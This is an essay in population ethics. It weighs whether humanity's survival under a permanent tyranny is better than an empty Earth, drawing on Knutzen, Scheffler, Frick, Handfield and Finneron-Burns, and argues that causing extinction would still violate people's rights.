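Someone could believe that life under a tyranny contains more bad than good and still want humanity to continue for the sake of something other than welfare. In one earlier version of the tyranny, the suffering of farmed animals reduced the value of the next generation from 1,800 to −200 on the total view. If this regime never falls and every later generation is also worth −200, survival is better than an empty Earth only if each generation brings some further good worth more than 200.

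The simplest proposal is that human existence is so valuable in itself that any world with people is better than any world without them. Scheffler (2012) mentions this view in *The Afterlife* but does not find it very plausible. It implies that a world where everyone is tortured for life is better than an empty one. More modest proposals value survival for particular things that people have or do, which an empty Earth would lack. Each of these proposals can fail in a bad world if a regime has already destroyed the thing in question.

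### Unfinished projects

In 1978 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett wrote that it would be a shame if humanity's story stopped soon, because it had been exciting and included long-term endeavours that "aren't yet complete". He treated this as a personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn it into a reason that other people should accept:

1. Humanity has begun some shared projects whose goals are worth reaching.
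2. Reaching those goals, or getting closer to them, would be good even if it made nobody better off.
3. Extinction would stop these projects.
4. So extinction would be bad in a way that does not depend on welfare.

Knutzen's main example is science, which aims at a systematic understanding of nature. He calls the value of getting closer to such a goal progress-value. Art probably has no such goal. After seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, Picasso reportedly said that we had "learned nothing in twelve thousand years". Continuing to make art may still be good, but its value would be perpetuation-value, the value of keeping a good thing going.

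Premise 2 is the controversial one. Knutzen supports it by arguing that finding out how common intelligent life is in the universe would seem meaningful even if future discoveries left people's welfare unchanged. He also considers the objection that a long history of discoveries might be pointless if it benefited nobody. Similarly, it would be pointless for people to form a chain of lights across the planet that would look beautiful from space if nobody was there to see it and the people holding the lights got nothing out of it. Knutzen replies that people care about understanding nature and share in what their successors achieve, like the early runners in a relay race.

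The reply is weaker under the tyranny. The regime might keep a few hundred physicists in a closed institute and forbid everyone else to study. Knutzen suggests that a project may need enough people, though not everyone, to find it meaningful. He also admits that science has often belonged to privileged classes, sometimes at the expense of other people's projects. The physicists might make real progress, but it is hard to see why this should console the prisoners who mine their uranium. If the regime let knowledge decay, the argument would give no reason to continue, because it applies only while things are changing for the better.

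More surprisingly, the argument doesn't count overthrowing the regime as unfinished business. Knutzen thinks that we should build just institutions if humanity continues, but that the need for justice is not a reason for humanity to continue. An empty Earth would contain no injustice either. On this view, the regime's injustice gives the 300 million a strong reason to fight it, but not a reason to have children to continue the fight. Knutzen allows that some goals, such as human freedom, are partly about justice and partly about what makes life worth living, so a free society might still count as an achievement worth waiting for.

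Some philosophers think we owe it to people who made sacrifices in the past to carry on what they began. Knutzen is sceptical. Under a permanent tyranny the argument would be weak anyway, because the people who died resisting the regime wanted their grandchildren to be free, and humanity's survival alone would not achieve that.

Knutzen says that these projects would have some weight even if welfare almost always outweighed them, but he does not say how much they weigh against suffering. They might make up for a loss of 200, but there is no basis for saying they would make up for 11,400, the loss on the strictest negative utilitarian view.

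The value of achievement could even count against survival. In *A good exit*, Handfield discusses the idea that what matters is the highest point humanity reaches. He doubts this idea but can't refute it. He quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who observes that many people think Muhammad Ali's boxing career would have been better without his last two fights. If human history is like a career, a thousand years of poverty and police rule after its best period might make that history worse as a whole.

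### Why the living need successors

Scheffler begins with people's attitudes to what happens after they die. He asks his listeners to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their deaths. He thinks most people would be profoundly dismayed, and that few would first weigh the end of love and creativity against the end of torture and oppression.

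Scheffler also thinks that many activities would lose their point if humanity were about to end. A cure for cancer may take several generations to find, and most of the patients it would help are not yet alive. The search would still have a point if a researcher died before it succeeded, but probably not if everyone else died soon afterwards. The same applies to reforming an institution, protecting a forest or bringing up a child. In a passage printed in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that the end of the human race "poses a far greater threat" to our ability to treat things as mattering than our own deaths do.

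Part of the dismay comes from imagining our friends and children dying in the disaster. To separate this from dismay at having no successors, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile. Nobody dies early, but according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people in the story lose interest even in food, sex and nature. James invented these reactions, so they are weak evidence of how real people would behave. Some people might find enough meaning in friendship and music to live well as the last generation.

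The argument for survival is that much of what people do is worthwhile only if others come after them, so extinction would make the lives of existing people worse. This argument doesn't assume that creating happy people makes the world better, but it depends on a broad idea of welfare, in which a person's life can go worse because of what happens to their work after they die.

Handfield shows how this reason could lead to a bad result. He divides a generation's wellbeing into private goods, such as pleasure and health, and shared goods, which it receives when later generations carry on its projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each later generation under the tyranny gets −4 per person from private goods, and that any generation gains 3 per person if another follows it. One more generation would give the present one 3 and would itself have −4, for a total of −1. With two more, the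 present generation still gains 3, the next has −1 and the last has −4, for a total of −2. Each extra generation would lower the total, even though every generation would benefit from having successors.

Handfield calls this a tragic conflict. He thinks it arises only when all later generations will probably have grim lives, because otherwise later good lives might make up for ten or twenty bad generations. So it applies to a permanent tyranny, but not to one with a reasonable chance of recovery.

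The people of a bad world may still have projects that need later generations to continue them. A mother who secretly teaches her daughter a banned language wants the daughter to have someone to speak it to. The survival of a community may matter more to her than to someone in a free country whose language is safe. But a person who spends all day finding food and avoiding the police may have few plans that depend on the next century. Scheffler says he is describing his own attitudes and those of people who share them, and he does not claim they are universal.

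The regime can also turn the next generation against the present one. Scheffler says that when people we care about outlive us, the future seems less like a room full of strangers and more like "a party one had to leave early". If schools train children to report their parents, the parents may see the future as worse than one full of strangers. Handfield allows that successors could make our lives go worse by destroying what we valued or committing terrible injustices. Parents might then have a reason not to want successors, even if those successors would enjoy their own lives. Handfield thinks such a sharp break between generations is unlikely, though a government that controls every school could cause one more easily than most.

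Even if nearly everyone wanted humanity to continue, that would not prove that it should. Handfield warns that people's attachment to their own projects may stop them from recognising when they would be better off extinct.

### The value of humanity itself

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not only for what it does for anyone. He thinks the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. This would give us a reason to prevent extinction even if adding happy lives does not make the world better.

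In *'Humanity'*, Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's account of what makes humanity special, which lists language and rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history. Frick also points out that we can cherish a thing without wanting more of it, so valuing humanity doesn't commit us to making the population as large as possible.

Finneron-Burns replies that sustaining humanity requires creating some people. We can preserve the Great Sphinx without building more sphinxes, but humans die, so humanity is more like a forest that survives only if somebody plants new trees. In *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, Frick (2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, and so accepts a strong reason not to create miserable lives. Under the tyranny, the 300 million can't produce another generation of the same size without creating 30 million victims whose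 lives are worse than nothing. Frick's reason to sustain humanity then conflicts with his reason not to create those victims.

In another passage that Finneron-Burns quotes, Frick limits his claim, saying that the value of humanity gives us a reason to ensure that it survives "in a flourishing state", not that it "grimly soldiers on". She applies this to a case she calls "Hell on Earth", where every human lives a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government, and concludes that Frick should accept that extinction would not be bad in this case.

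The tyranny of the 300 million is less extreme. Its people still talk, reason, teach their children and know right from wrong, and nine in ten have lives worth living, leaving aside the farmed animals. They have most of the capacities on Frick's list but little freedom to use them. When fire damages a cathedral, people who value it usually want to repair it rather than pull it down. Frick could say the same about humanity if the damage is reversible. If the regime is permanent, his reason for survival depends on whether the capacities are valuable even when people can hardly use them.

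A regime could also destroy the capacities themselves. Frick imagines a series of human generations that each start from nothing, unaware that earlier ones existed. He says the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. A government that burned the books and rewrote history every thirty years would come fairly close to this.

### Agency that fails and agency that oppresses

Frick's list suggests that people's ability to choose and act may also be good in itself. Agency helps people escape from bad worlds too, but the escape rate already includes that benefit, so adding it separately would count it twice. To test whether agency has value of its own, we need cases where it has little effect on what happens.

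In Greaves's "Secret lock-in", a resistance movement organises against a regime that it can never defeat. Its members form their own aims, keep promises to one another and take risks for people they love. They can still decide whether to shelter a fugitive or what to tell their children about the past. Mary McCarthy made a similar point when she said that the death of a man shot for political agitation might at least have meaning. If we admire these lives and not just their intended results, we probably think that agency can be good even when it fails.

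This is less clearly a reason for humanity to continue. Knutzen's point about justice may also apply to freedom. If people exist, we should respect their choices and remove whatever prevents them from choosing. But a world without people contains no one who lacks freedom. Many people who care deeply about liberty would not say that they should have more children to create more free choices. To use agency as an argument for survival, we have to hold that its existence makes the world better, not only that it matters to those who have it.

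Suppose we accept this and give each person an agency score from 0 to 10, in the same units as welfare. Officials and their families score 10, ordinary subjects 2 and prisoners 0. The 30 million officials contribute 300 and the 240 million ordinary subjects contribute 480 (in millions), for a total of 780. Adding this to the −200 from welfare makes the next generation worth 580, so survival is better than an empty Earth.

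But much of the officials' agency is power over other people. If that agency counts for nothing, the next generation is worth 280. If it counts as a bad thing of the same size, the total is −20, and an empty Earth is slightly better. It seems more sensible to separate an official's power to choose who goes to prison from her freedom to choose her own friends and career, since only the freedom is a good that anyone could have.

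Now suppose the regime tightens its control until only its 3,000 rulers can choose anything. They assign everyone else's work, home and spouse, and the police punish anyone who makes a plan. If we count each person's agency separately, 3,000 people with a score of 10 each contribute 0.03, which barely offsets a loss of 200.

We get a different answer if we measure agency by how much of the world people control. The rulers make all the decisions that 300 million people would make in a free country, so by this measure no agency is lost, although fewer people hold it. But the total amount of control can't be what people care about when they value freedom. An absolute dictator's own liberty does not make up for the liberty his subjects lack. If agency is a reason to prefer survival, it has to be agency that many people have over their own lives.

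It would be true but misleading to say that "humanity" keeps its options open. The rulers could still decide to free everyone, but nearly every human would be waiting for someone else to choose.

Having more choices isn't always better either. Under Hook's nuclear ultimatum, a town would have to choose between handing over its resistance fighters and dying with them. A police officer who makes a father decide which of his sons to send to prison gives him a choice he would do almost anything to avoid. Oppression often works by making people take part in it, so some of the agency that survives under a tyranny may be part of what is wrong with the tyranny.

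### The free-will defence

Arguments that give agency great weight resemble the old free-will defence of God, which tries to explain why a good and all-powerful God lets people torture one another. According to this defence, a world with free people is better than one without them, and even God can't make people free and also guarantee that they never misuse their freedom.

A reader commenting on *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* mentions this defence while arguing that a thoughtful future under human control could still be terrible. People in that future might care more about giving agents free will than about preventing harm. Someone with these values might excuse the tyranny's prisons because the officials who run them act freely.

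Hardly anyone accepts this excuse in ordinary life. A policeman who could easily stop a murder can't defend himself by saying he respected the murderer's freedom, because the murder ended the victim's freedom. Likewise, leaving the officials free to act badly deprives 30 million prisoners of nearly all their agency.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because God, as believers describe him, could stop the guards and leave everyone alive, while someone who must choose between the tyranny and extinction can't. Extinction would also end the prisoners' freedom as well as the guards'. So a person can prefer survival partly because of agency and still think that anyone able to free the prisoners should do so at once.

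The objection is harder to answer for people not yet born. If the tyranny is permanent and the 300 million have another generation of children, they know that about a tenth of those children will become victims. They are in something like God's position, creating people while knowing what others will do to them. They might say that the agency of the other nine-tenths makes up for it. But the victims, who suffer most of the harm, receive almost none of this good, and it would be difficult to justify to them the decision to create them.

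### From ranking to permission

Even if these goods together are too small, and an empty Earth would be better than the tyranny, it doesn't follow that anyone may cause human extinction. Most people think, for example, that a doctor must not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others, even though one death is better than five.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, say most people agree that extinction would be very bad and that causing it, or failing to prevent it, would "therefore" be very wrong. Even if this inference is sound, it doesn't follow that causing extinction would be acceptable if extinction were not bad. It could still be wrong for another reason, such as what it would do to the people alive at the time.

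*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) divides views about extinction into three types: equivalence, further-loss and pro-extinctionist. People who hold an equivalence view object only to how extinction happens, not to the absence of humans afterward, but they can condemn killing 300 million people as strongly as anyone else.

The most direct objection to such a killing is that people have a right not to be killed. Most of the 300 million have lives worth living and presumably want to keep living. Many prisoners may want to live too, perhaps to see their children again, even if an outsider estimates that their lives contain more bad than good. That estimate does not cancel their right, though it might be a reason to help them, or to help them die if they ask.

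Consent could remove this objection, but only for those who give it. If 299 million people agreed to die, the remaining million would have the same right to live as before. Young children could not consent. A peaceful extinction through childlessness would require much less of people, because nobody would have to give up their life, but every couple who could have children would have to agree to have none. A group that secretly sterilised the population would kill no one, but it would still take something enormously important from people without their consent.

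In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) reaches a similar position from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably object to any principle that allowed it. She argues that, on this theory, extinction can be wrong because of the pain or death it causes existing people, or because of the psychological trauma, but not because civilisation is lost or future people are never born. Killing the 300 million would therefore be wrong even if nothing of value would ever have come after them. Voluntary extinction would be much easier to defend, though the despair that Scheffler expects in a last generation might count as trauma.

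The last generation would still have no right to demand successors. A composer may be miserable because nobody will hear her music in a hundred years, but she can't require strangers to have children to give it an audience.

Valuing survival also raises a problem of consent, since nobody agrees to be born. Handfield points out that many people accept a moral constraint against harming innocent people to benefit oneself. If creating a wretched life harms the person who lives it, a generation that has wretched children so that its projects can continue may be breaking this constraint. In that case, he writes, "extinction would be compulsory". He leaves open whether creating such a life is a harm.

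For most couples under the tyranny, the constraint would be about risk, since their child would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of becoming a victim and a much better chance of a life worth living. Parents in a prison camp, whose child would almost certainly grow up there, have a far stronger reason not to have a child. But even if a couple had a duty not to have children, that duty would not give anyone else permission to kill them.

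Some people will reject the distinction because they think the right act is always the one with the best outcome. On that view, a painless killing that led to a better world would be right. They would still need to be very sure of how they ranked the outcomes, since they could never undo a mistake. Others accept rights but think that they give way when the stakes are high enough. If everyone in a world were in agony, had no hope of relief and begged to die, rights and consent would give little reason to keep them alive. In the tyranny, however, most people want to live. Anyone who could kill all 300 million without resistance might well be able to free the prisoners instead.

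Ranking survival higher also does not permit every way of securing it. A regime worried about a falling population might force women to have children. Even if another generation would make the world better, those women would have the same kind of objection as people facing death at the hands of someone who wanted an empty Earth.
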